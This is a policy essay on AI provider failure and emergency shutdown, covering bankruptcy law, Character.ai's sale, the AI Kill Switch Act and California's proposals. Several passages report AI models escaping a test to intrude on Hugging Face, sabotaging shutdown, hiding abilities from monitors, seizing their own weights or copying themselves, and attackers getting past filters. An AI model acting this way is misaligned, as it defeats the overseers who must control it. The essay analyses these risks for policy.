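American law has two main procedures for an insolvent company. Under Chapter 7, the company stops operating and a trustee sells its assets, so an AI service would shut down. Under Chapter 11, the company keeps operating while it reorganises or looks for a buyer. The provider in the Friday case would almost certainly want Chapter 11.

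The automatic stay, the freeze on claims that follows a bankruptcy filing, also covers contracts. According to the textbook chapter *Bankruptcy and Insolvency Issues*, the company Codex tried to end its agreement with a computer-equipment supplier shortly after the supplier filed for bankruptcy, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that Codex needed the bankruptcy court's permission. Clauses that end a contract because one side has become insolvent are also generally unenforceable. A cloud company therefore couldn't cut off an AI provider's chips merely because the provider had filed for bankruptcy. This gives the provider some of the protection that banks have to arrange through their financial contracts.

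The stay doesn't supply money, however. The provider must still pay for the chips it uses after filing, and an unpaid landlord can ask the court to release it from the lease. Companies in Chapter 11 often borrow to cover such costs and pledge nearly everything they own as collateral. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, in *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, expect borrowing to be hard for AI companies whose rights in their data and models are split among several owners, because lenders can't be sure what they could seize.

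The company then decides which of its unfinished contracts to keep ("assume") and which to abandon ("reject"), aiming to get the most for creditors. Suppose the hospital pays $10,000 a month for a service that costs $14,000 a month to run, on terms the provider agreed to while it was trying to grow. The provider has a strong financial reason to reject that contract, however important the letters are. The hospital can then only claim damages alongside the other creditors.

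A bankrupt provider can't always keep the contracts it wants. Many licences for data, software and other companies' models forbid transfer, and bankruptcy courts usually enforce that for non-exclusive patent and copyright licences. Courts disagree about whether the bankrupt company may keep using such a licence itself. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) lists the Third Circuit among those that forbid it without the licensor's consent, even if nobody plans a transfer. That federal appeals region includes Delaware, where many companies file. The problem matters most to smaller companies that build on someone else's model, because a frontier provider owns its main model.

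Selling the business as a whole would help customers most, because the buyer could keep the service running. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code allows such a sale "free and clear" of old debts and claims, usually after an auction. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* warns that this protection covers only what the bankrupt company did. If the model was trained on copyrighted text without permission, the buyer could still face claims over its own use of the model. No court has settled whether a company may keep using a model after the licences for its training data end.

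Personal data raises another difficulty, because the company can't sell it in breach of its own privacy policy unless the court appoints a privacy ombudsman and then considers the sale. In 2025 state attorneys general intervened when the genetic-testing company 23andMe tried to sell its customers' records, and the court eventually approved a sale to a non-profit connected with the founder, as Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* recounts. These checks protect users, but they take time, during which the provider has to keep paying for chips.

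### Holding a copy, or renting access

Customers who license technology have special protection if the licensor goes bankrupt. Lubrizol had paid for the right to use a metal-coating process owned by Richmond Metal Finishers, which went bankrupt and rejected the licence so that it could sell the process on better terms. An appeals court allowed this in 1985. Technology companies protested, and in 1988 Congress added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code. If a bankrupt company now rejects a licence of intellectual property, the licensee can choose to keep its rights for as long as the contract runs, provided it goes on paying.

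Section 365(n) gives the licensee no right to "specific performance", a court order requiring the bankrupt company to do the work it had promised. So the licensee can use the technology but can't demand that anyone maintain or operate it. Its rights stay as they were just before the filing and don't cover later inventions, according to FindLaw's *Bankruptcy Code Section 365(n) Protects Licensees Right to Continued Use*. Even ordinary software may be useless on those terms if the customer has no source code, as Mondaq's *What If Your Software Provider Goes Bankrupt?* points out.

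The US Justice Department's dispute with the software company Inslaw shows the value to a customer of having its own copy. The department ran Inslaw's case-tracking software on its own machines. When Inslaw filed for bankruptcy in February 1985, the department kept using the software and installed it in 23 more offices. Inslaw argued that this breached the automatic stay in bankruptcy, but a federal appeals court disagreed.

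The hospital group has no such copy. It sends each recording to the provider's machines and gets text back. Baker Donelson's lawyers think a licence to secret model weights probably qualifies under section 365(n), but that a contract framed around "access services" may not. Chafetz and colleagues similarly conclude that a bankrupt company building on somebody else's hosted model holds only a contractual right of access. Even if a court upheld the hospital's right to use the service, the ruling could be of little help, because nobody would be obliged to keep the machines running.

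Law360's *If Your AI Vendor Goes Bankrupt* (2026) raised the unsettled question of whether AI vendors count as utilities or critical vendors under bankruptcy law. A utility can't cut off a bankrupt customer over old bills if the customer gives assurance that it will pay for new service. A critical vendor is a supplier so necessary that the court lets a bankrupt customer pay what it owes that supplier ahead of other creditors. Utility status would therefore help a bankrupt hospital keep its model, while critical-vendor status would mainly help the AI company get paid.

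Neither label obliges a bankrupt AI company to serve a solvent hospital. The utility rule might help indirectly, because the AI company buys computing power from cloud companies. If a court treated that power like electricity, it would be harder for them to cut it off. But utilities are usually suppliers the customer can't replace, such as the local power company. If one accepts Sacks's point about five competing companies, the utility label is hard to apply to AI models.

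### What happened at Character.ai

Until late 2026 there was almost no experience of AI bankruptcies. The best-known was that of Builder.ai, which filed in Delaware in June 2025, but the case centered on allegations that the company had exaggerated what its AI could do. A year later, lawyers at Morgan Lewis concluded that the case had done little to settle the law.

Character.ai is a better test. The company, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's statement to the court. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, but its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. It cut computing spending to about $7 million a month in 2026, partly by adapting freely published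 models instead of developing its own. By August it was still losing $8–9 million a month, and many employees had left because they doubted it would survive.

Character.ai's app stayed online after the company filed for bankruptcy. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that subscriptions remained active, users could export their data, and the company intended to warn subscribers before changing paid features. Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the company's technology, an offer that other bidders could try to beat. The court approved the bidding rules on 4 November and set the auction for 1 December, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

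A new company backed by a venture fund won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid worth $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney got its licence. Under the deal, existing users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and a second bidder stood ready in case the sale fell through (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). When Character.ai announced the result on 2 December, a judge still had to approve both sales, and the company expected to complete them around the end of the month.

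Character.ai, an insolvent AI company, kept its service running for at least seven weeks and found a buyer for it without a living will or a special authority. This is fairly good evidence for the market view. The sale covered 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

But Character.ai was an easy case in some respects. An interruption would have upset people who were attached to their characters, but it wouldn't have stopped a hospital or a benefits office from working. A buyer could also take over adapted public models more easily than a secret frontier model that only a few engineers understood. And Character.ai was cheap to keep running. If it went on losing $8–9 million a month, the 80 days between the filing and the end of December cost it $21–24 million, almost as much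 as the cash it got for the app. Wexcombe would need $320 million for chips alone over the same period, unless it shut down everything except its critical uses.

Protection for users also came late. Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* reported that 42 state attorneys general tried to block the auction because they feared what a buyer might do with sensitive data, including children's. The final terms excluded accounts held by anyone under 18. A plan written a year earlier could have settled which accounts a buyer would get, although a company short of money might not have written one unless forced to.

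### What customers can do for themselves

Customers can prepare for an AI provider's failure without waiting for a law. teiss' *Are your AI providers sufficiently resilient?* advises companies to ask suppliers about their funding, back up critical data, test switching to another tool, and rehearse a day when an important AI service is offline.

The most useful precaution is a second supplier that the customer already uses. Suppose the hospital group sends 90 per cent of its recordings to its main provider and 10 per cent to a rival. Staff then know that the rival's letters are good enough, and the security checks and contract are already done. The hospital should also check the usage limit on the smaller account, since an account set up for 10 per cent of the work may not accept all of it at short notice, and ask which company's model the rival runs, in case both products depend on the same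 one.

A software layer like the one in Wexcombe's plan makes this practical, since an administrator can redirect every request to another model. The layer has to store separate instructions for each model. It also needs old recordings, with letters that doctors have approved, for testing the replacement before patients depend on it.

If both models fail, people have to do the work, and a drill shows how much of it they can manage. Suppose the hospital produces 400 letters a day and its remaining typists can type 150. After five days 1,250 letters are waiting, so the hospital needs to decide beforehand which patients come first. It might type letters the same day for people going home on new medicines and leave those for routine check-ups until later.

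Contracts help less than customers might expect, because the provider can reject them in bankruptcy.

| Contract term | While the provider is healthy | After it files for bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days' notice before closing the service | Time to switch | If the provider rejects the contract, only a claim for money |
| Right to cancel if the provider becomes insolvent | The customer may be able to leave before a filing | Generally unenforceable |
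| Return of data on request | The provider must hand over the files | Useful only while somebody keeps the storage running |
| Licence to the weights, with a copy held by a third party | A model the customer can run | Probably protected by section 365(n), if the customer has the chips and staff |
| No duty to buy from one supplier alone | Freedom to use a second supplier | The customer can move its work at once |

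A weekly export of its data protects a hospital better than the provider's promise to return the data. Baker Donelson's lawyers recommend having a third party hold a copy of the model's weights, but few hospitals could run a frontier model, and few frontier providers would agree to hand over the weights.

Customers also have too little reason to prepare, because other people bear some of the harm. Suppose a fallback costs a hospital $200,000 a year, and the hospital's AI provider has a 2 per cent chance of failing in any year. If a failure would cost the hospital $3 million, its expected loss is only $60,000 a year, so it won't buy the fallback. But if patients and other clinics would lose another $10 million, the expected loss to everyone is $260,000 a year, and the fallback is worth buying. This is a reason to make critical customers plan, as DORA already does for European banks, but it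 isn't by itself a reason to require living wills from AI providers.

### Objections to a special regime

Critics of a special regime worry that officially listing companies as too important to fail suddenly would make rescues more likely. Leicht explains why a company would want to be listed. Investors nervous about an AI bubble will be more willing to fund a data centre if the government seems to be backing its tenant. The company can also warn politicians that the whole economy will suffer if they stop supporting it. At present it can only hint at this, and a government label would make the claim official.

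Supporters can reply that investors were already guessing about a rescue in November 2025, when no label existed, and that a workable plan makes it easier for the government to refuse one. They can also design the rule without a label. Mehta's "Systemically Important AI Institutions" sounds like a list of companies the government can't let fail. A duty to file a plan once a provider's spending and critical uses pass a set level would give investors much less indication of what the government would do in a crisis. The objection is stronger against Mehta's version than against living wills in general, but it would apply fully to both if the first large provider to fail had a bad plan and the government bailed it out.

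Another objection is that compliance favours large companies. Some costs of a plan, such as lawyers, technical mapping and negotiations with the regulator, are as high for a small firm as for a large one. If these come to $10 million a year, a provider with $20 billion of revenue pays 0.05 per cent of it, and a challenger with $200 million pays 5 per cent. Leicht expects leading AI companies to be tempted to "kick away the ladder" once they have climbed it, so their support for such a rule would be a reason to scrutinise it.

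Exempting small providers deals with most of this, though a company just below the threshold might then turn away hospitals to avoid crossing it. Some of the duties would also help challengers, because customers can move to a smaller rival more easily if their provider has to offer data in a common format and support switching software. The present arrangement already helps large companies, because a hospital that worries about its supplier going bankrupt will tend to choose the biggest one it can find.

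Bankruptcy law doesn't help when a solvent company has to withdraw a dangerous model, because no court takes charge. The hospital might be entitled to a refund under its contract, but it would still need the second supplier or the typists by Monday morning.

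## The case for putting emergency shutdown first

People who put emergency shutdown first think that bank resolution solves the wrong problem. A failing bank's payment services are harmless, so the authorities can keep them going while they wind down the company. A dangerous AI model uses the same weights for useful and harmful work. The model that turns a doctor's dictation into a discharge letter could also help another user plan a cyberattack, so a method that keeps it running for the hospital may keep it running for the attacker.

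A planner who starts from this worry wants to stop the model quickly, and a duty to protect customers can delay that. Suppose a rule obliged Wexcombe to move all 140 of its critical uses to a fallback before it stopped its main model, and each move took an engineer two hours. With twenty engineers working, the dangerous model would keep running for another 14 hours. Supporters of shutdown would stop the model first and help the hospital afterwards.

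Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that companies should never deploy an advanced model without a reliable off switch (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). In the same announcement, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network adds that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will win customers their competitors can't. That may be true of buyers who worry about what an agent could do to their systems, but a hospital has less reason to pay extra for a supplier that can cut it off within minutes, unless the supplier also gives it another service to switch to.

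A company with a working shutdown switch may also hesitate to use it. *Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, raised the concern that companies would be less willing to pull a model once many other products relied on it, since stopping it could cause serious economic harm or even lead to deaths. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days, before many people could come to depend on either. Two products are thin evidence, but the concern is reasonable. An official who knows that a shutdown order will stop ambulance dispatch in three cities will wait for more proof than one who knows that the dispatchers practised without the model last month. So even someone who cares only about stopping dangerous models has a reason to want fallbacks ready.

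### When only part of the service is dangerous

The argument for putting shutdown first assumes that nobody can separate the hazard from the useful service, but this is often possible. O'Brien and his colleagues adapted incident-response methods from computer security and described five ways a company can correct a model already in use: restrict particular users, limit how often people use it, remove a capability, forbid certain uses, or shut it down.

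They illustrate the choice with two invented cases. In one, a company raises its hourly limit on customer requests, which lets automated agents work without long interruptions for the first time. Some people use the agents to destabilise a small country's government, and other agents hunt for trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services and energy companies. Because the danger came from agents working at high volume, the limit removes much of it while the most important work continues.

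In the other case, attackers use a leaked rival model to write requests that get past the company's filters, and the company's model starts giving out dangerous biological information. The company considers keeping the model on for approved customers, but attackers could break into any account left open, so it can't keep the service running without also keeping the hazard. It withdraws the model from everyone and helps safety-critical customers switch to weaker systems or to people.

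| Where the danger lies | What has to stop | The hospital's letters |
|---|---|---|
| One customer misuses the model | That customer's account | Continue |
| The model has one dangerous ability, such as designing viruses | Requests and answers of that kind, if filters can catch them | Continue |
| Agents take harmful actions by themselves | The agents' access to tools and networks | Continue, though staff may have to send them by hand |
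| Attackers can get past the filters from any account | The model, for nearly everyone | Stop, or continue through a few closely guarded accounts |
| The model evades monitoring or resists being stopped | Every running copy | Stop |

On the Friday afternoon, though, nobody may know which row applies. Testers who find that a model can help design a virus may need days to learn whether a filter reliably blocks such requests. Retraining won't settle the matter because, as O'Brien and his colleagues point out, the usual training steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing the ability to give them. A cautious company would stop the model widely and reopen it in stages as it learned more, so it would need to know which customers to reconnect first.

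The danger also grows with the number of customers Wexcombe has to reconnect. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers have a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of taking over any one approved account. If Wexcombe keeps its model on for all 140 critical uses, each with its own account, the chance that attackers get into at least one within a week is about 62 per cent. If it keeps the model on only for the 15 uses with no workable fallback, the chance is about 10 per cent. The fallbacks that customers arranged in advance for the other 125 uses have cut the risk by more than four-fifths, though whether 10 per cent is acceptable depends on what an intruder could do with the model.

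### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill would give new emergency shutdown powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency. Lieu's announcement cites the July intrusion by an OpenAI model into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the Commerce Department's use of an export law against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

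The bill covers companies that operate a covered AI system or a product that contains one, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Systems that a company offers only for personal, academic or non-commercial use don't count.

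The bill would not cover a laboratory that has spent $300 million training a model and hasn't sold it, however dangerous the model, but it might cover a software company that earns $600 million from a product built on someone else's model. The Secretary would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of the bill becoming law and then every year, considering the burden on small businesses, national security and how developers release their weights.

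The government could order a company to act only after a "covered incident", which means one of four things:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- a model hides an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
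- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission

The last item is broad, because it has no minimum level of harm. An agent that ignores an instruction while handling a power company's accounts might qualify. The bill covers people's misuse of a model much more narrowly. If a criminal persuades a model to help make a weapon, and the model isn't hiding anything or pursuing a goal of its own, the order couldn't be issued until there had been ten deaths or $100 million of damage.

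Neither of the events that prompted the bill fits these definitions neatly. An incident has to happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test, so the government and the company could disagree about whether the test was over. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models because they had dangerous abilities, which the definitions don't cover. Wexcombe's plan, in which a bad test result is enough to withdraw the model, would therefore start before the government could act.

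Within 90 days the Secretary would also have to make rules requiring every covered company to maintain the technical means to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

Dependent users get only weak protection, and only at the next step, when the Secretary writes the rules. The Secretary "shall consider" requiring a graduated set of measures. A company might slow the model down, disable one capability, suspend the whole system, shut it down, or move an operation that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

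The bill requires the Secretary only to consider backups, so the Secretary could decide against them and still comply. A provider whose hospital customers had no fallback would then have broken no rule. The bill also leaves switching to a backup off its list of actions for an emergency order, although its wording would probably allow the Secretary to order it. Even a firm rule would have limits, because a provider can offer a hospital its older model but can't hire typists to work there.

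The phrase "deployment-corrections framework" appears in the title of the bill's main section, and most of its measures match the 2023 paper's list, so the drafters probably knew the paper. They kept the idea of slowing or narrowing a service before stopping it. They left out the measure that would help a hospital most, a list of approved customers who keep access when everyone else loses it.

A company that received an emergency order would have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records. This would allow investigators to work out what went wrong, and the model to return if the company can repair it. The company would also have to tell each operator or user about the order and how it might affect them, but only as soon and as far as is "practicable". The notice may never reach a hospital that buys its dictation through a software firm. Afterwards, the Secretary would have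 to check by audit or inspection that the company had complied, and report to Congress.

The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and if there is no response, the request is denied. If the order arrives at 6 p.m. on a Friday and the company petitions at the last moment, it could wait until 6 p.m. the following Friday for an answer. By then the hospital from the earlier example would have 1,250 letters waiting. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The bill gives the hospital no such right, so it would have to rely on the provider to argue its case.

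A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other breaches. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so either maximum fine would exceed its daily sales. A company with revenue of $65 billion a year, roughly the rate that Reuters reported for Anthropic in August 2026, takes in about $178 million a day, so the larger fine would be about 11 per cent of its daily revenue. The Attorney General could also sue to enforce an order, which would probably worry a company of that size more than the fine.

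The bill appears to have gone no further than introduction and referral to a committee by December 2026. Any bill that has not passed lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A rival, the FRONTIER Act, also contains an emergency shutdown power, but it would permanently override state laws. In *AI #179 Part 2*, written before he had studied the bill in full, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that nobody could enforce it if the responsible federal official chose not to. According to UA.News' *Anthropic proposes court blocks for risky AI models*, a bipartisan group of senators discussed another bill in September that would let the government block the release of dangerous models, but Congress did not advance it after the election recess.

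### What California asked, and the answers it got

SB 1047, which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) links his change of mind to growing public alarm about catastrophic harm from AI.

On 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed executive order N-9-26, which gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The agencies had to say whether a kill switch for frontier models was technically feasible, whether it would work, and whether independent experts could keep checking it, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The order itself did not require companies to build a kill switch,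 according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

Anthropic sent its proposals on 15 October and OpenAI on 20 October. The Russian technology site iXBT compares them in *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*. Anthropic wants the state's attorney general to be able to ask a court to suspend a model temporarily once independent testing has confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. The suspension could cover the model's deployment, the company's internal use of it and its further development. Anthropic also proposes technical "circuit breakers" that can isolate one agent, one customer, one deployment or the whole model. According to UA.News, which relays a Channel NewsAsia report, Anthropic opposes a legal duty to build switches that stop an entire system because it thinks targeted measures work better.

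OpenAI would accept a legal duty to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and to use them when a threat arises. It dislikes the word "switch" because no single mechanism works for every system. Depending on the problem, staff might need to stop a training run, isolate an agent, cut off its tools or network access, or suspend the service. OpenAI would divide these duties among developers, computing providers and the businesses that deploy models, according to what each controls.

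The two proposals differ more on who decides to shut a model down than on engineering. Under Anthropic's proposal, a reluctant company could keep a dangerous model running until the evaluators finished their work and the court heard the case. OpenAI's proposal relies on the company to act even when doing so would reduce its revenue. Sanchit Vir Gogia, a Greyhound Research analyst quoted by iXBT, wants independent overseers to examine a developer's failures to act as well as the measures it takes.

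The agencies went further than either company in their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom released on 18 November, two days after its date. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Anadolu news agency, state officials could order a company to halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. The order would apply while a court reviewed it, although the company could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed.

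Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes the shutdown power as a backstop for cases where a company refused to act. Companies would have to show that they can shut their models down, and the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that companies would prepare containment procedures with their cloud providers. Independent testers would regularly check that a model can't resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The agencies regard a complete shutdown as a last resort and acknowledge, as OpenAI did in its letter, that copies on independent outside servers are hard to stop.

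| Proposal | What sets it off | How much stops | While the company objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already happened | Whatever is proportionate, up to everything | The order stays in force |
| Anthropic's letter | A catastrophic risk that an independent check has confirmed | One agent, one customer, one deployment or the whole model | The model can run until a court suspends it |
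| OpenAI's letter | A threat that calls for the company's emergency mechanisms | Training, an agent, its tools or the service | The company carries out the shutdown itself |
| California's agencies | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or loss of control | The least that removes the threat | The order stays in force unless a court blocks it |

California's trigger is better suited to forced withdrawal than the federal bill's, because officials could act on a test result before anyone was hurt. The least-restrictive rule does not mention dependent users, but it would protect many of them, since a problem with one customer's agents would not justify cutting off a hospital. However, press accounts of the agencies' recommendations do not mention any requirement to prepare or test a fallback for cases where the whole model has to stop. Without such a requirement, hospitals would be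 no better prepared for a necessary shutdown.

None of these recommendations is law yet, and the state cannot order such a shutdown until the legislature gives it the power. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who won the November election to succeed Newsom, intends to work with them to turn the recommendations into law, according to Al Bayan.

### What the companies rehearse

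AI companies have already begun to practise for emergencies, though the public knows very little about how. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, based on Axios reporting, describes private exercises at Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Leaders work through scenarios in which an AI system out of human control damages banks, telecommunications, or power and water supplies. They also consider how to explain such an event to Congress afterwards. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios but said it doesn't treat them as inevitable.

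These reports show that the companies hold discussions, but not that anyone has switched off a widely used model as a drill, timed the shutdown, or called a hospital to check whether its typists were ready. A real test matters because switches can fail. Tom's Hardware also mentions a start-up that had to pause its testing after a kill switch failed to stop an agent, though it gives few details.

Private exercises also can't reveal conflicts between companies' plans, which a regulator holding several of them could notice. Suppose Wexcombe plans to respond to a dangerous flaw by sending its critical users to a rival, while the rival plans to suspend its own model whenever a competitor reports such a flaw. Each plan is sensible alone, but together they leave the hospital without either model. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that laboratories' safety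 policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how different organisations would respond together if prevention failed. Those organisations might first discuss their plans with one another during a crisis.

Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. A public authority would publish scenarios, and laboratories, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do, at what point, and with what resources. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts in the plans, then use drills and real incidents to improve the scenarios. Companies with good plans might qualify for government contracts, and a company could lose a bond if it failed to act at the point set in its plan. He expects resistance, because publishing that point in advance takes away managers' freedom to decide later.

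The registry is only a proposal, and its scenarios would cover many emergencies besides shutdown. But it would let the same reader see both the hospital's plan and the provider's plan, which neither the federal bill nor the companies' private exercises would do.

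## Are AI services critical and hard to replace?

If an AI provider closed tomorrow, most of its customers would lose a convenience, but a few, like the hospital group in the Friday case, would be in serious trouble within days. The case for requiring wind-down plans is stronger the more customers resemble the hospital group, and weaker if rivals could take those customers on quickly, as Sacks assumed. Bank regulators have a test that covers both how much customers depend on a service and how easily it can be replaced.

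### The test regulators use for banks

The FSB's *Recovery and Resolution Planning for Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2013) sets two conditions for a critical function. The bank must provide the function to outsiders, and a sudden failure to provide it must be likely to materially harm them, spread trouble further or undermine market confidence. These effects must result from both how much outsiders need the function and how large a part the bank plays in supplying it. EU law uses almost the same wording, according to guidance from the SRB, the EU's authority for failing banks.

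Regulators apply the test in three steps. They first ask how many people the failure would hurt, how soon, and whether customers could see it coming. Next they look at who else supplies the service, whether those suppliers would want the customers, and how much time and money switching would take. Finally they consider the bank's share of the market. If a bank that handles 40 per cent of a country's card payments stopped, shops couldn't all move to its rivals within hours, but few shops would be affected if the bank handled only 1 per cent.

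A service isn't critical if customers can replace it quickly and cheaply, however many people use it. The FSB also treats criticality as a matter of degree and warns customers not to rely more heavily on a service just because regulators have listed it.

The FSB's test needs to cover public safety before it fits AI. The FSB wrote it to protect the economy and the financial system, so it generally leaves out severe harm to a small number of customers. An AI service might not count as critical even if its failure would endanger patients at three hospitals. Covering public safety would mean counting a service as critical when its failure affects far fewer customers.

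### A chatbot, a fraud filter and a hospital

A general chatbot reaches the most people and is probably the least critical of these uses. Someone who wants help with an email can use a rival's chatbot or wait. ChatGPT's outage on 3 September 2026 drew more than 340,000 reports on the tracking site Downdetector, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*, but the number of reports is a poor measure of harm. A working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that ChatGPT outages are associated with changes in trading volume, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices. Some investors apparently rely on the chatbot, though a day of unusual trading is much less serious than a day without payments.

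The answer would change if a large group of people used one chatbot for something urgent and had no alternative. This would happen if a benefits office closed its telephone line and sent every claimant to a chatbot.

In the FSB's terms, fraud detection is a "critical shared service", which is work by a bank's own unit or an outside supplier whose sudden failure would seriously impede a critical function. The critical function here is payments, which the fraud filter supports. Fraud detection doesn't count as a critical function because a bank does it for itself.

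Suppose a bank handles 2 million payments a day and its AI model flags 4,000 for staff to check. The bank's old rules would flag 40,000, but its staff can check only 5,000. If the model stops and the bank goes back to the old rules, it must delay the other 35,000 flagged payments each day or let them through unchecked. Like Shelby, Galletti and Goldman doubt in *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly?* that banks still have the staff and older checks their fallback plans rely on.

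This matters for frontier AI providers only if the bank uses one of their models. Many fraud filters are smaller statistical models that run on the bank's own machines and would keep working if every AI laboratory closed. The bank in the Friday case is exposed because it sends its alerts to the provider.

A model built into a hospital or utility system is the strongest candidate for a critical service that is hard to replace, because its users can't quickly switch to another. A hospital has to connect the replacement to patient records, test it on old cases and get approval from whoever is responsible for safety. How long an organisation can manage without a model depends on the task. A water company could go a fortnight without one that summarises maintenance reports, but an hour may be too long if the model decides which pumps to run during a flood. Hospital discharge letters fall in between.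 A day's delay is a nuisance, but after a week family doctors are treating discharged patients without knowing what medicines the hospital has put them on.

An AI service is critical if switching to a replacement would take longer than the user can cope without it. For example, the service is critical to a hospital that can cope for two days but would need ten to connect a new model. If the hospital already sends a tenth of its recordings to a rival provider, it can switch in an hour, and the service is no longer critical.

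| Use | If it stops | Replacing it | Verdict | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Many people lose a convenience | Minutes, if rivals have room | Not critical | An urgent use with no other channel, or rivals with no spare capacity |
| Fraud detection in a bank | Payments slow down or fraud rises | Hours with working rules, weeks without | Critical where the bank has scrapped its old checks | The bank runs the model itself, or has tested its fallback at full volume |
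| Model inside a hospital or utility | Harm to patients or the public, within hours or weeks depending on the task | Days or weeks of connecting and testing | Critical for urgent tasks | A second model already in use, or staff who have shown they can manage |

The FSB similarly said that common standards and compatible systems can make a bank's function less critical. It also accepted that customers may not reasonably be able to bear the cost of preparing for an unlikely failure. This is quite likely true of a small hospital, which is one reason to have the AI provider do some of the preparation.

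### What regulators have counted

The best public figures on dependence come from the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's surveys of British financial firms in 2022 and 2024, reported in the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). Outside suppliers implemented 33 per cent of the firms' AI uses in 2024, up from 17 per cent in 2022. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that frontier providers sell, accounted for 17 per cent of all uses. Firms rated about 12 per cent of those foundation model uses, or about 2 per cent of all AI uses, as highly material.

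That small number supports a narrow rule over a broad one. But the firms judged their own uses, and the figures date from 2024, before many firms had given agents much work. Counting uses one by one also misses the problem Shelby described, where several minor tools in one firm run on the same model and stop at the same time.

The same survey shows the market for models becoming more concentrated. The top three model suppliers accounted for 44 per cent of the suppliers firms named in 2024, up from 18 per cent in 2022. The top three cloud companies had about three-quarters of usage. The 44 per cent figure counts mentions, so it doesn't show how much work each supplier did or how many firms had a backup ready. A bank that names three suppliers may use one for customer service, another for writing software and another for reading contracts, and be unable to replace any of them.

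Switzerland's financial regulator found in 2024 that more than 90 per cent of the institutions using AI used chatbots from AI firms. Many smaller institutions depended entirely on outside suppliers for their AI.

Very few regulators have measured how hard these services would be to replace. The FSB questioned its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many tracked whether financial firms bought AI from outside suppliers, but few assessed which of those services were critical, and the FSB found little sign that anyone was studying in depth how they could be replaced. The surveys generally go to banks and insurers, not to the AI suppliers, who would know more about spare capacity. As a result, there are reasonable data on how widely financial firms use outside AI but almost none on how long they would take to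 switch.

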